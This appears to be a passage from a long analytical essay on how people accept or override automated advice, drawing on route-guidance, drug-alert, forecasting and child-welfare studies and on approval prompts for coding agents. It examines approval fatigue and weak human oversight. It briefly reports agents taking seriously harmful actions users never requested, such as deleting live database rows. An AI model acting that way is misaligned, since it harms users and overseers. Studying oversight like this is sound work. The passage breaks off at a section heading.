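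These drivers changed their behaviour when they changed roles, so someone who is independent-minded when driving may not be equally so when approving an AI's output. Pay, navigation and monitoring all changed together, so it isn't clear which of them mattered. Uber drivers, though monitored, still took longer routes to and from airports when high demand had pushed up the fare per mile.

Passengers may also discourage useful deviations. On JFK trips where the Uber driver took a shorter route than the matched taxi, Liu and colleagues found that the shorter the Uber trip was by comparison, the less likely the driver was to get a high rating. They think passengers dislike drivers leaving the GPS route because passengers can't easily tell a shortcut from an attempt to raise the fare. This is an inference, since they compared the Uber's distance with the taxi's and not with the route on the driver's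 screen. If they are right, an Uber driver who knows a better way has less reason to use it.

An approver's manager may be in the same position as a driver's passenger. A manager who sees every delay but never hears about the accidents that refusals prevented will make approving safer for the approver, while one who investigates every accident and ignores delays will encourage refusals. This is again reasoning rather than evidence, but it suggests that accountability favours whichever choice is easier to defend to the person watching, which may not be the better one.

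### How often Claude Code users refuse

The most direct figures on people approving AI outputs come from Anthropic, which reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. They refuse plans 13 times as often as individual actions, so the high approval rate for permission prompts can't be explained by people accepting everything an AI system shows them.

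Several differences between plans and prompts could account for the gap. Plans are fewer, because each covers a whole task, and they concern goals the user has set. Users also lose little by refusing a plan, because the agent hasn't started yet and can revise it. Many of the 39% may therefore come from people who saw nothing dangerous in the plan but wanted changes, much as a commuter might look at the suggested route and pick another. Users may also ask for plans mainly on difficult tasks, where the agent is more likely to get something wrong. Anthropic's figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

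The 97% also leaves out many actions, because it covers only the prompts that users still allow to appear. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules allowed practically any command. About 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

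People who switch off approval prompts may be making a reasonable trade-off. In 80 of the 290 reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed, the user had let the agent act without asking. According to the paper, such users accept the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, though they also interrupt the agent more often.

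### Does fatigue explain the approvals?

Anthropic suggests that many users click "allow" by reflex. The company acknowledges that the approval rate alone can't show this, because most commands are probably safe and an attentive user would allow them too. It commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on a coding task in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it never caused anything dangerous to run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command.

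Testers who saw the command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, while those who saw it after 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites research showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings and monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else. A developer at a permission prompt has usually seen many similar prompts and is busy with other work.

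But fatigue that built up during the session can explain only about 4% of the 910 failures. If all 1,053 testers had blocked the command at the early rate of 17%, about 179 would have caught it, 36 more than the 143 who did. Some testers may have arrived with a habit of clicking "allow" from their everyday work, which this calculation doesn't measure. Automation bias is another possible cause, since it can affect the first prompt as much as the fiftieth.

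The setting may also help explain the low starting rate. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may not have known which files mattered. They also had little to lose, because they would still be paid if a command wiped out an environment that someone else had built for the study. A developer with a morning's uncommitted work in the folder has a much stronger reason to read the prompt. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and may have concentrated on finishing the coding task.

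Neither explanation accounts for the fall from 17% to 5%. The stakes stayed low throughout, and testers should have done better as they became more familiar with the project. Fatigue is a plausible cause, but so is learning, since someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has some reason to expect that the next will be harmless too. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and Anthropic doesn't say how it decided when the command would appear, so the testers who saw it early may also have differed from the start from those who saw it late. If hasty testers got through more prompts, the late group would have included more of them.

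Real users also let harmful actions through in their own projects. Anthropic used an AI model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, the figure doesn't show how likely a user is to catch a dangerous command.

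Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the experiment in its announcement that an automated check would replace most prompts, and that change looks better if people review prompts poorly. The number of testers who blocked the command is probably accurate, but the experiment is weak evidence of what developers would catch in their own work.

Hospitals have had a similar problem with alerts to doctors for much longer. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of these alerts and found only one that gave a measurable definition of alert fatigue. They propose measuring it as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. They add that fatigue is a more likely explanation for overrides when their rates are similar across different types of alert.

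The testers' results are suggestive by the first standard, although the fall is between different people and within single sessions. The contrast between prompts and plans is evidence against general fatigue by the second standard, since Claude Code's users apparently still have the energy to reject a plan.

### Why doctors override drug alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug, the hospital's software may warn that the drug could interact badly with another one the patient takes. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies of these alerts and estimates that clinicians override 79.8% of them, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

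The doctor has already chosen a drug when the alert recommends thinking again, so overriding the alert lets the prescription go ahead, just as clicking "allow" in Claude Code lets the agent's work go ahead. A single habit of clearing away interruptions could therefore produce both the 80% override rate and the 97% approval rate, even though overriding and approving look like opposite responses. In one way, the doctor is closer to the driver than to the approver, because the original prescription is a ready alternative to the computer's advice, like a commuter's regular route.

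If so, a large number of requests pushes people towards whichever response lets them get on with their work, whether or not that means agreeing with the computer. No study has tested this by switching which response lets people continue, but it fits what researchers report about false alarms. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss alerts that could prevent harm.

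Overriding an alert can be sensible or dangerous. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, between 3.2% and more than 90% of overrides were inappropriate. Override rates also vary within a single type of alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reports rates from 2.1% to 87.1% for alerts about prescriptions for older patients.

The design of the alert may explain some of this variation. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital whose software checked prescriptions at three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they applied to, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped only 1% (517 of 52,146). The levels differed in the problems they covered as well as in how hard they were to ignore. Some reminders dealt with problems that the hospital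 considered low-risk, so doctors may have had better reasons to ignore them.

Doctors can also be selective about a single alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined an alert about a group of common painkillers that includes ibuprofen, for patients whose genes make them break these drugs down slowly. Doctors accepted it in 1,479 of 2,361 cases (63%). They overrode it 60% of the time when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but in only 37 of 949 cases (4%) when the patient had not. The overall override rate stayed between 34% and 40% in every year from 2020 to 2024, with no lasting rise. The large difference between the two groups suggests that doctors were not dismissing the alert out of fatigue.

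## Does unfamiliarity make people accept advice or reject it?

People tend to reject unfamiliar options when they have a familiar alternative, and to accept advice when they don't. For example, doctors overrode the painkiller alert far more often when the patient had taken such a drug before.

Samson and Sumi's drivers avoided recommended roads that they didn't know, yet they started out on the recommended route more often on occasional trips than on commutes. Commuters can reject an unknown side street because they have an alternative they've used hundreds of times. In a strange city every road is unknown, so ignoring the app doesn't put the driver on a familiar one. Even slight familiarity can give a driver an alternative, as with the student who ignored his app on the way to a museum because he preferred a road he had driven once, the day before.

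A person can also be unfamiliar with the system that gives the advice. A commuter who has just installed an app knows the roads but not how often the app is wrong, while a taxi driver on holiday may be using a familiar app on unfamiliar roads.

| What is unfamiliar | Example for a driver | Possible counterpart for an approver | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One option, in a setting the person knows | A new side street on the way to work | An unusual way to fix a bug in the developer's own code | More overrides |
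| The whole setting | A city the driver has never visited | A programming language the developer has never used | More acceptance |
| The system | A newly installed navigation app | A newly installed coding agent | Depends on how well the system turns out to work |

### Regular journeys and strange places

An early field trial in Berlin gave drivers an in-car guidance system called LISB. About 23% of users "almost always" followed its guidance on familiar journeys, compared with about 62% in unfamiliar areas, according to *Using Travel Simulation to Investigate Driver Response to In-Vehicle Route Guidance Systems* (Firmin and Budhiraja, 2005).

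Using questionnaires from the same trial, Bonsall and Joint (1991) report in *Driver Compliance with Route Guidance Advice* that drivers thought poorly of the routes LISB recommended for regular journeys but much more highly of its guidance to new destinations. The guidance may have been worse on regular journeys, at least compared with routes that drivers had refined over years. Or it may have been equally good everywhere, and drivers noticed its faults only where they knew better routes. A poor route through an unfamiliar district looks much like a good one, so we can't tell from drivers' opinions which explanation is right.

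Drivers also want a different kind of help in places they know. Firmin and Budhiraja cite a study in which 76% of respondents preferred guidance to information in unfamiliar areas, but only 13% did in familiar ones. Guidance gives the driver a route, while information describes the traffic and lets the driver choose the route.

Familiarity can also affect choices that drivers explain in other ways. Payyanadan (2018), in *Understanding the Influence of Familiarity on Route Choice Among Older Drivers*, suggested lower-risk alternatives to the routes that older people drove. They took the alternatives when they were unfamiliar with the route, and otherwise preferred familiar routes, which they thought were shorter, more direct and nearly free of traffic. Unfamiliarity may also explain some of the complaints about roundabout routes in Samson and Sumi's study.

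Knowing an area doesn't always lead people away from the recommended route. Gotts and Bonsall (1993), in *Drivers' Response to In-Vehicle Route Guidance Information Systems*, asked 18 drivers to make three trips through a part of Leeds they hardly knew. On one trip, an experimenter in the back seat secretly triggered directions from a speech synthesiser. The directions brought drivers closer to the recommended route, but so did having made the same trip once before. A driver who has learned the best route will take the one a good system recommends, even without its directions.

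### The same roads in a known and an unknown city

The most careful test of familiarity used a driving simulator. Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz (1998), in the Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems*, recruited 48 people aged 18 to 35 who had lived in Seattle for an average of 10.8 years. Each person made two trips from downtown Seattle to a shopping mall in nearby Bellevue, and two across an invented "New City". New City had the same road layout as Seattle, but the researchers rotated its map by 90 degrees and filmed its streets elsewhere in Washington state. One screen played video of the road ahead, and another showed a map on which the driver chose each of the route's seven stretches of road.

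The system reported traffic but did not tell drivers which route to take. Drivers had to request the report for a stretch before they could enter it, so they saw the report for every stretch they drove, though they could discount it. They started each trip with a $15 bonus and lost up to $2.14 for each stretch off the fastest route and half of the remaining bonus for each stretch with heavy traffic.

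On the first two trips, all the reports were accurate. On the last two, one group received accurate reports for five of the seven stretches (71%) and the other for three (43%).

With accurate reports, drivers lost an average of $10.34 per trip in Seattle and $8.67 in New City. They asked for information about as often in both cities (32.3 and 29.8 times per trip, not a significant difference), so they had the same information in Seattle but used it less well. Kantowitz and colleagues suggest that drivers in a familiar city may discount a traffic report, or form a "mental weighted average" of the report and what they already believe.

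Before each trip, drivers marked a preferred route on a paper map, and they did not follow it more closely in Seattle than in New City. On the first and last trips they followed 48.2% of their planned route in Seattle and 66.7% in New City, and on the middle two trips the cities did not differ. Local knowledge seems to have affected drivers' choices along the way, and not just made them stick to their planned routes.

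After each stretch, drivers rated their trust in the system and their confidence in their own judgement from 0 to 100. Overall, trust was about the same in the two cities. Across all trips, self-confidence was higher in Seattle, at 76.6 compared with 71.7.

Kantowitz and colleagues interpret these ratings with a rule from research on people who run industrial processes. Operators leave the automation in charge when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and take over when their self-confidence is higher than their trust. Suppose a driver's trust stays at 74 and their self-confidence matches the average in each city. They would take over in Seattle, where the average is 76.6, and rely on the system in New City, where it is 71.7. A driver can therefore become more willing to accept advice because their self-confidence falls, even if their trust in the system stays the same.

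The rule describes a tendency, and the experiment can't show that the ratings caused the choices. Kantowitz and colleagues point out that people may use a system because they trust it, or say they trust it because they have just used it. The five-point gap in self-confidence was statistically significant but small.

Drivers' trust fell when a report proved wrong and rose again when the next reports were accurate. It did not always recover fully, especially in the group whose reports were wrong more often (the 43% group). In that group, average self-confidence overtook average trust on the last two trips. When the researchers analyzed the cities separately, this happened only in Seattle, where drivers felt they had something besides the reports to rely on.

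Errors reduced trust whether or not they did harm. Average trust was 71.3 after a report of heavy traffic on a road that was actually clear and 68.8 after a report of a clear road that was actually congested, but the difference was not significant. A system that warns too often may therefore lose about as much trust as one that misses real problems, even though missed congestion cost these drivers far more money.

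Kantowitz and colleagues concluded that drivers still found 71% accuracy acceptable. They also state that inaccurate reports did more harm in Seattle, but drivers' losses rose less there than in New City when the reports became inaccurate. They attribute the smaller rise to a $13 limit on the loss from a single trip, which left less room for losses in Seattle to grow.

### Why earlier experiments disagreed

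Kantowitz and colleagues describe two simulator experiments from 1991 that reached different conclusions about familiarity. In Bonsall and Parry's experiment, drivers made repeated journeys through an invented road network and accepted less advice as they got to know it. Allen and colleagues used a real network around the Garden Grove Freeway in southern California and found that familiarity made no difference to drivers' choices. The researchers suspected that even the drivers they had classed as familiar might not know the streets around the freeway well.

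Bonsall and Parry's drivers learned the roads and the guidance system at the same time. The quality of the advice varied, so they may have become less compliant because they had noticed the system's faults rather than because they had learned the roads. Bonsall and Joint analysed results from the same simulator and found that acceptance depended on both the driver's knowledge of the network and the reliability of earlier advice.

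The Seattle experiment can partly separate the two. Its drivers always changed city between the first and second trips, so any improvement must have come mainly from practice with the system. Their average loss fell from $9.80 to $9.20, and their trust did not decline. Drivers who get used to a system that works seem to make better use of it. But because the reports were accurate on both trips, the experiment doesn't show that drivers would keep accepting advice from a system that often fails.

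### When it is right to defer

A visitor who accepts more advice than a local may be making the best use of what each knows. Suppose that an app and a driver both estimate how long a detour will take. Their errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Write s for the typical error of the system and h for the typical error of the person (in statistical terms, the standard deviations). If the person gives a weight of w to their own estimate and 1 − w to the app's, the average squared error of the combined estimate is

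w²h² + (1 − w)²s².

This is smallest when

w = s² / (s² + h²).

Suppose the app is typically wrong by 6 minutes. A local who is typically wrong by 3 minutes should give their own estimate a weight of 36 / (36 + 9) = 0.8, while a visitor who is typically wrong by 12 minutes should give theirs 36 / (36 + 144) = 0.2.

Now suppose the app predicts that the detour will take 20 minutes, the local and the visitor both expect it to take 30, and the main road takes 25. The local's combined estimate for the detour is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 28 minutes, so the local stays on the main road. The visitor's is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 20 = 22 minutes, so the visitor takes the detour. The local is right to override the app and the visitor is right to follow it, even though both disagree with it by 10 minutes.

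By this standard, the Seattle drivers relied too much on their own knowledge. When every report was accurate, s was zero, so the ideal weight on drivers' own beliefs was also zero in either city. The Seattle drivers had no way of knowing this. Their extra losses are evidence that people use local knowledge even when a system has better information. The losses don't show that local knowledge is usually useless, since knowledge of the real Seattle would have helped more on its real roads.

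The calculation also depends on the person's errors being independent of the system's. If the errors have a correlation of r, the best weight becomes

w = (s² − rsh) / (s² + h² − 2rsh).

For the visitor, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the weight from 0.2 to zero, because s² and rsh are then both 36. The same could easily happen with an approver who understands a command only through the agent's explanation of it. The approver's judgment may feel like a second opinion but add no information to the agent's.

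More importantly, the formula minimises the average error, whereas people often appoint an approver to catch rare and serious ones. Suppose the app's map is missing a locked gate, and the detour will take an hour. A local who knows about the gate will expect 60 minutes and reach a combined estimate of 52, which is ample reason to refuse. The visitor still expects 30 minutes, reaches a combined estimate of 22, and drives to the gate. Relying mostly on the app was sensible for the visitor, but it meant the visitor no longer served as a check on it.

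### Disasters away from home

Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, collected news reports of 158 serious incidents involving navigation devices, in which 52 people died. In 37% of incidents the reports didn't reveal whether the driver was local. In the rest, 78% of the drivers were away from their home region. One of them drove into a swamp on a road her device had recommended, and explained, "I don't know the area at all."

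Many of these drivers lacked information that locals would probably have had. Of the incidents with an identifiable technological cause, 64 (53%) involved missing or incorrect details about a road. Thirty of these concerned the road's physical condition, such as its width or surface, and 17 concerned the clearance under a bridge. A Canadian couple in rural Nevada chose their device's "shortest path" option, which took them along a little-maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died.

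Lin and colleagues acknowledge that people probably use navigation more away from home, so the 78% does not by itself show that navigation is more dangerous for visitors. If half of all guided trips were away from home, visitors would have had about 3.5 times as many incidents per trip as locals (78 divided by 22). If 78% of guided trips were away from home, the two rates would be equal. Newspapers also report deaths more readily than lucky escapes, and some of the drivers were distracted by the device, not misled by it, including one who killed a cyclist while using the zoom function.

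A visitor can still check a route in some ways. Bonsall and Joint found that people accepted advice more readily when it pointed towards the destination, when the road was clear, or when other drivers' behaviour supported it. Visitors can use these cues without local knowledge, and in daylight they can also see a hazard such as a swamp. Someone reviewing code in an unfamiliar programming language may have fewer such cues, because harmful code can look ordinary.

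### Developers in unfamiliar code

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents. Most were experienced programmers, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers tended to trust an agent when it did something they knew little about. One said that when an agent used a library they had never worked with, they would usually "have to trust the model".

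Another developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Approval fatigue can't easily explain this acceptance, because the developer did the work that tired approvers skip. But a newcomer to a language may read a line carefully and still not recognise a well-known mistake. The people who checked emissions figures for Beck and colleagues similarly missed most of the errors that they could only have spotted by understanding the reporting rules.

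Developers described controlling agents more closely when they knew the code. One approved every line the agent wrote for a larger system, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how it worked. Another sometimes reviewed an agent's changes to existing code more strictly than a person's. A third told the agent which solution was correct before it began, when a task had several possible solutions. This developer resembles a commuter who can reject an unfamiliar route because they already have a usual one.

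However, developers also had more to lose in existing systems than in experiments. One was happy to let an agent "run wild" on prototypes. Developers may check familiar code more closely because a mistake would affect colleagues and customers, and the interviews can't separate this reason from familiarity itself.

One developer tried to make up for missing knowledge by giving two different agents the same prompt and trusting their answers more when they agreed. This helps to the extent that the agents make different mistakes. If both learned the same error from similar training data, their agreement is misleading.

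It is harder to say how common this kind of deference is. Dhanorkar and colleagues don't report how many of the 17 people they interviewed trusted agents more in unfamiliar contexts, and interviews can't show whether the code people accepted was wrong. Mitchell and colleagues write that experts over-rely on AI too, especially slightly outside their expertise. They cite three other works for over-reliance among experts, but their example of someone slightly outside their expertise comes from Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews, so the two papers aren't independent evidence on that point. The papers also share an author, Samir Passi.

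Experiments offer limited help because most of those that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices. Anthropic's test with a dangerous command can't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity either, because all the testers were working outside their own projects. A direct test would give experienced developers the same kinds of planted errors in a programming language they know and in one they don't, with the same consequences for missing them. If developers follow the same pattern as drivers, they should reject fewer wrong changes in the unfamiliar language, and perhaps fewer correct ones too.

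### When familiar code becomes unfamiliar

Developers may lose track of a project as an agent writes more of it, whereas drivers learn a road by driving it. One developer in Dhanorkar's interviews spent quite some time working out how to make a very small change, something like a font size, because an agent had written the code. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents in *Hedwig* (2026), 12 named the erosion of their own understanding of the code as a main concern.

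If this happens, a developer can begin a project like a commuter, with strong opinions about how to do things, and end up like a visitor. After approving hundreds of changes, they might accept more because they no longer know the code well enough to object.

The same process may affect drivers, though less strongly. Lin and colleagues cite a laboratory study suggesting that navigation devices can impair people's memory of their surroundings. A driver who follows the app on every commute may therefore learn less about the area than the number of trips would suggest, though they still see the roads each time.

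### Getting to know the agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. At the time, the product asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

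Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the rise doesn't show that experienced users reject more overall. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and rarely needs to interrupt, but after switching to automatic approval, the same person can only stop an action by interrupting. A fair comparison would count refusals as well as interruptions, and check how many of each stopped a real mistake.

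The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of those turns needed an interruption.

The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them on February 18, 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable had probably stopped using it long before reaching that number. Part of the increase in automatic approval may therefore come from their leaving, and part from people who had always wanted fewer prompts and eventually found the setting.

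Experience had the opposite effect in Berlin, where Bonsall and Joint found that drivers generally used LISB less over time. The two systems differed in many ways, but the contrast shows that people don't automatically accept more advice from a system as they get used to it. One possible reason comes from the Seattle experiment, where drivers' trust rose and fell with the accuracy of the reports they had just received.

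Claude Code was also improving while its users gained experience. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff may have intervened less because they had grown used to the agent, because it needed less help, or both.

Familiarity with an agent can make a person's trust more selective. One developer in Dhanorkar's interviews had a sense of what the agent tended to get wrong and what it got right "almost all the time", and used this to plan work with it. But someone can learn an agent's habits in one programming language and then rely on that knowledge in another, where the agent makes different mistakes that are harder to spot. Anthropic's figures measure only people's experience with Claude Code, so a user with 750 sessions might be an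 expert in the project or new to its programming language.

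## Do people override when they know or want something the system does not?

People override recommendations when they know something relevant that the system lacks, but they often adjust them about as much when they know nothing useful. They also override because they have other goals, such as less work, and a record of overrides seldom shows which reason applied. Someone approving an AI agent's action may also have private information, but it affects their decision only if the request reminds them of it.

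Familiarity with an area is different from private information about a particular recommendation. A commuter may know every street on the way to work but know only what the app shows about this morning's traffic. A visitor who can see a locked gate ahead has private information even on a first trip.

### Correcting an error or expressing a preference

People can override a recommendation because they know something that shows it is wrong, or because they have a different goal. If an app looking for the fastest route directs a driver to a closed road, the driver corrects an error by turning off. A driver in no hurry may also avoid a toll road to save money, even when the app is right that it is the fastest route. The drivers Samson and Sumi studied left recommended routes for both reasons.

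One way to tell whether a driver overrode the app because of something they knew or something they wanted is to ask whether correcting the app's information would change its route. If its map showed a road closure, the app would choose another route, much as the driver did. But correcting the map would not make the app avoid a toll road that is faster. The driver would have to change the criteria the app uses to choose routes, such as by turning on a setting to avoid tolls.

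| | Private information | Different goal |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | The recommended road is closed | The toll road is faster, but the driver is in no hurry |
| Warehouse packer | The items don't fit in the recommended box | The items fit, but only with careful arranging |
| Developer at an approval prompt | A colleague still needs the files that the agent would delete | The new code would work, but the developer wants a simpler solution |
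| Effect of overriding, by the system's own measure | Usually an improvement | Usually a loss |

A company that evaluates overrides only by travel time would count the driver's choice to avoid a toll (last row) as a mistake.

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites earlier theoretical work that lists different information and different objectives as separate reasons a person and an algorithm might do better together than either alone. Data from a large retailer suggest that different information can make overrides helpful, while different objectives can make them harmful. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a short summary of the retailer research, reports that managers improved on a model's forecasts when there was little historical data or conditions were very uncertain. Their overrides could do harm when they were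 influenced by stakeholder pressure or poorly designed incentives. Managers are most likely to know something the model lacks when data are scarce or conditions are uncertain, and to want something other than an accurate forecast when pressure or incentives influence them.

People may disagree about whether an override reflects what someone knows or what they want. Amazon has been testing software that recommends how to assign warehouse workers. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying one by Business Insider, describes managers who ignored the recommendations or asked engineers to turn off the automation. Some believed they needed more people than the software recommended, which would be private information if they were right. Others wanted to keep workers in their own area to maintain its output, which may not be best for the warehouse as a whole. Amazon disputed the report's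 premise and said it was testing the software in only a few warehouses, where managers still made the final decision.

When a manager keeps ten extra workers, the record looks the same whether the manager knows something the algorithm does not or simply wants more staff. An internal Amazon document argued that the company could not really measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions. Enforcement would show what happens when everyone follows the algorithm, but it would also stop managers from acting on problems they can see.

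*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a less drastic approach, a framework for measuring how much information a person's decisions contain that an AI's decisions do not. It could be used to test whether approvers' refusals help predict which actions would cause harm, after accounting for all the information the system had. If they do, the approvers probably have relevant private information. If they don't, the refusals may still express a legitimate preference, but they aren't catching errors.

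### Knowing when private information matters

People with useful private information may still use it badly. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked people to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. The researchers expected participants to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using about the same weights for every product, whether or not they had valuable private information about it. Participants did tend towards this "naïve advice weighting", which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

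Suppose a shop sells 100 sandwiches in an ordinary week, and an algorithm predicts this correctly. Without the algorithm, the manager would guess 80. The next week there is a school fair nearby, which the manager correctly expects to add 40 sales, but the algorithm has no data about it. The table shows what happens if the manager averages the two predictions in both weeks.

| | Ordinary week | Week of the fair |
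|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's prediction | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own prediction | 80 | 120 |
| Average of the two | 90 | 110 |
| Algorithm's prediction plus the effect of the fair | 100 | 140 |
| Actual sales | 100 | 140 |

In the ordinary week, the manager has no extra information and makes a correct prediction worse. In the week of the fair, the average is 30 too low, although the manager and the algorithm together had enough information to get it right. Ignoring the algorithm wouldn't fix this, because the manager's prediction of 120 still includes a poor guess about ordinary sales. The best method is to start from the algorithm's figure and adjust it only for the fair.

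To do this, the manager has to know that the algorithm's figure leaves out the fair. Otherwise, adding 40 might count the same sales twice. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues made clear which information the algorithm used, though not how it worked, and prediction error fell by 25%. In a third, they encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, which reduced error by 34%.

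These results don't transfer directly to approval prompts, because participants could adjust a number by any amount, while an approver can't average "allow" and "refuse". The nearest equivalent would be an approver who refuses requests at much the same rate whether or not they know something relevant. The experiments make this plausible but didn't test it.

### Pricing houses with a photo the AI lacked

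Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*, tested what happens when people know exactly what information the AI lacks. Participants estimated the prices of 15 houses in southern California. For each house, they gave their own estimate, saw the AI's, and then adjusted the AI's figure as they thought best. Everyone saw the address, size and number of bedrooms and bathrooms, which the AI had also used. A randomly chosen half also saw a photo of the house. The researchers stressed that the AI had no access to the photos.

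The analysis covered 101 of the 120 participants, after outliers and people who had entered impossibly high prices were removed. The table shows how far, on average, the estimates were from the listed prices.

| | Without the photo | With the photo |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person adjusting the AI's estimate | $160,095 | $148,009 |

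Working alone, people were less accurate than the AI, even with the photo. But those who had the photo reduced the AI's error by $15,071, or about 9%. Those without it reduced the error by only $2,985, which was not statistically significant. A person who is less accurate than the AI can therefore still improve its estimates if they have information it lacks.

However, participants who saw the photo achieved only part of the possible improvement over the AI. In a longer analysis of the same experiment, Hemmer et al. calculated that if these participants had always used the better estimate, their own or the AI's, their error would have been $61,970 lower than the AI's. They achieved $27,860 of that reduction, or 45%, while the group without the photo achieved 34% of a smaller possible reduction.

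People lost nearly half of what they had gained through adjustments that made the AI's estimate worse. The average loss was $12,789, even after subtracting the benefit from cases where people ended up closer to the true value than either original estimate. Without the photo, the loss was $11,483, which was not significantly different. The photo therefore led people to make more useful adjustments but didn't noticeably discourage harmful ones. This fits the finding by Balakrishnan and colleagues that people keep adjusting when they have little to add.

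Both experiments suggest that people need help to recognise when their own information is worth acting on. Overconfidence may be one obstacle. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people fact-checking with AI predictions responded too little to confident ones, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information and less because they underestimated the AI. If that holds elsewhere, showing people how often their own judgement is wrong should help more than assuring them that the AI is good.

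Another obstacle is that the person's information may overlap with the system's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models someone who has private information and an AI recommendation but may combine them imperfectly. The value of the recommendation depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. People can misjudge this through correlation neglect, treating related information as if it were independent. A driver who hears about a traffic jam on the radio and then sees it in the app may feel doubly sure, even if both reports came from the same road sensor.

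### Case knowledge at a child-abuse hotline

At work, people may have to find the information the system lacks themselves, and their goals may also differ from the system's. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-abuse hotline use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses hundreds of data points from public records to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that a child will later be placed in foster care. A call screener talks to the caller, checks other records, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision.

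Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation with the tool, and two supervisors make 14 decisions. They asked staff to think aloud while deciding, which gives better evidence of their reasons than an interview weeks later. But these 21 decisions are too few to show how often each reason changed the outcome.

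How much workers relied on the score depended on what they knew about the case beyond the tool's data, what they thought the tool was good at, pressure from the organisation, and whether the tool's prediction matched the decision they had to make. The tool's goal differs from the staff's. It predicts a future placement in foster care, whereas they have to decide whether the present report needs an investigation, so even an excellent prediction could be a poor basis for their decision.

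Some disagreements are hard to classify as a difference in knowledge or a difference in goals. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes a worker who objected that a prison term from ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today." The worker was objecting to the record's effect on the score, so the system already had that information. Without a follow-up question, we can't tell whether the worker knew something about the family's present life that made the record irrelevant, or thought that an investigation should address present danger, however well an old record predicts a future placement.

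The supervisors' job is closer to that of someone approving an AI's output. They read a report of the case, the screener's recommendation and the score, but they didn't take the call, so they learn of a hesitation in the caller's voice only if the screener wrote it down. Disagreeing with a high score also means extra work, because they must go through an override process to close a case that scores 18 or more without an investigation. So supervisors may have less private information than screeners and more reason not to use it.

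### Avoiding extra work

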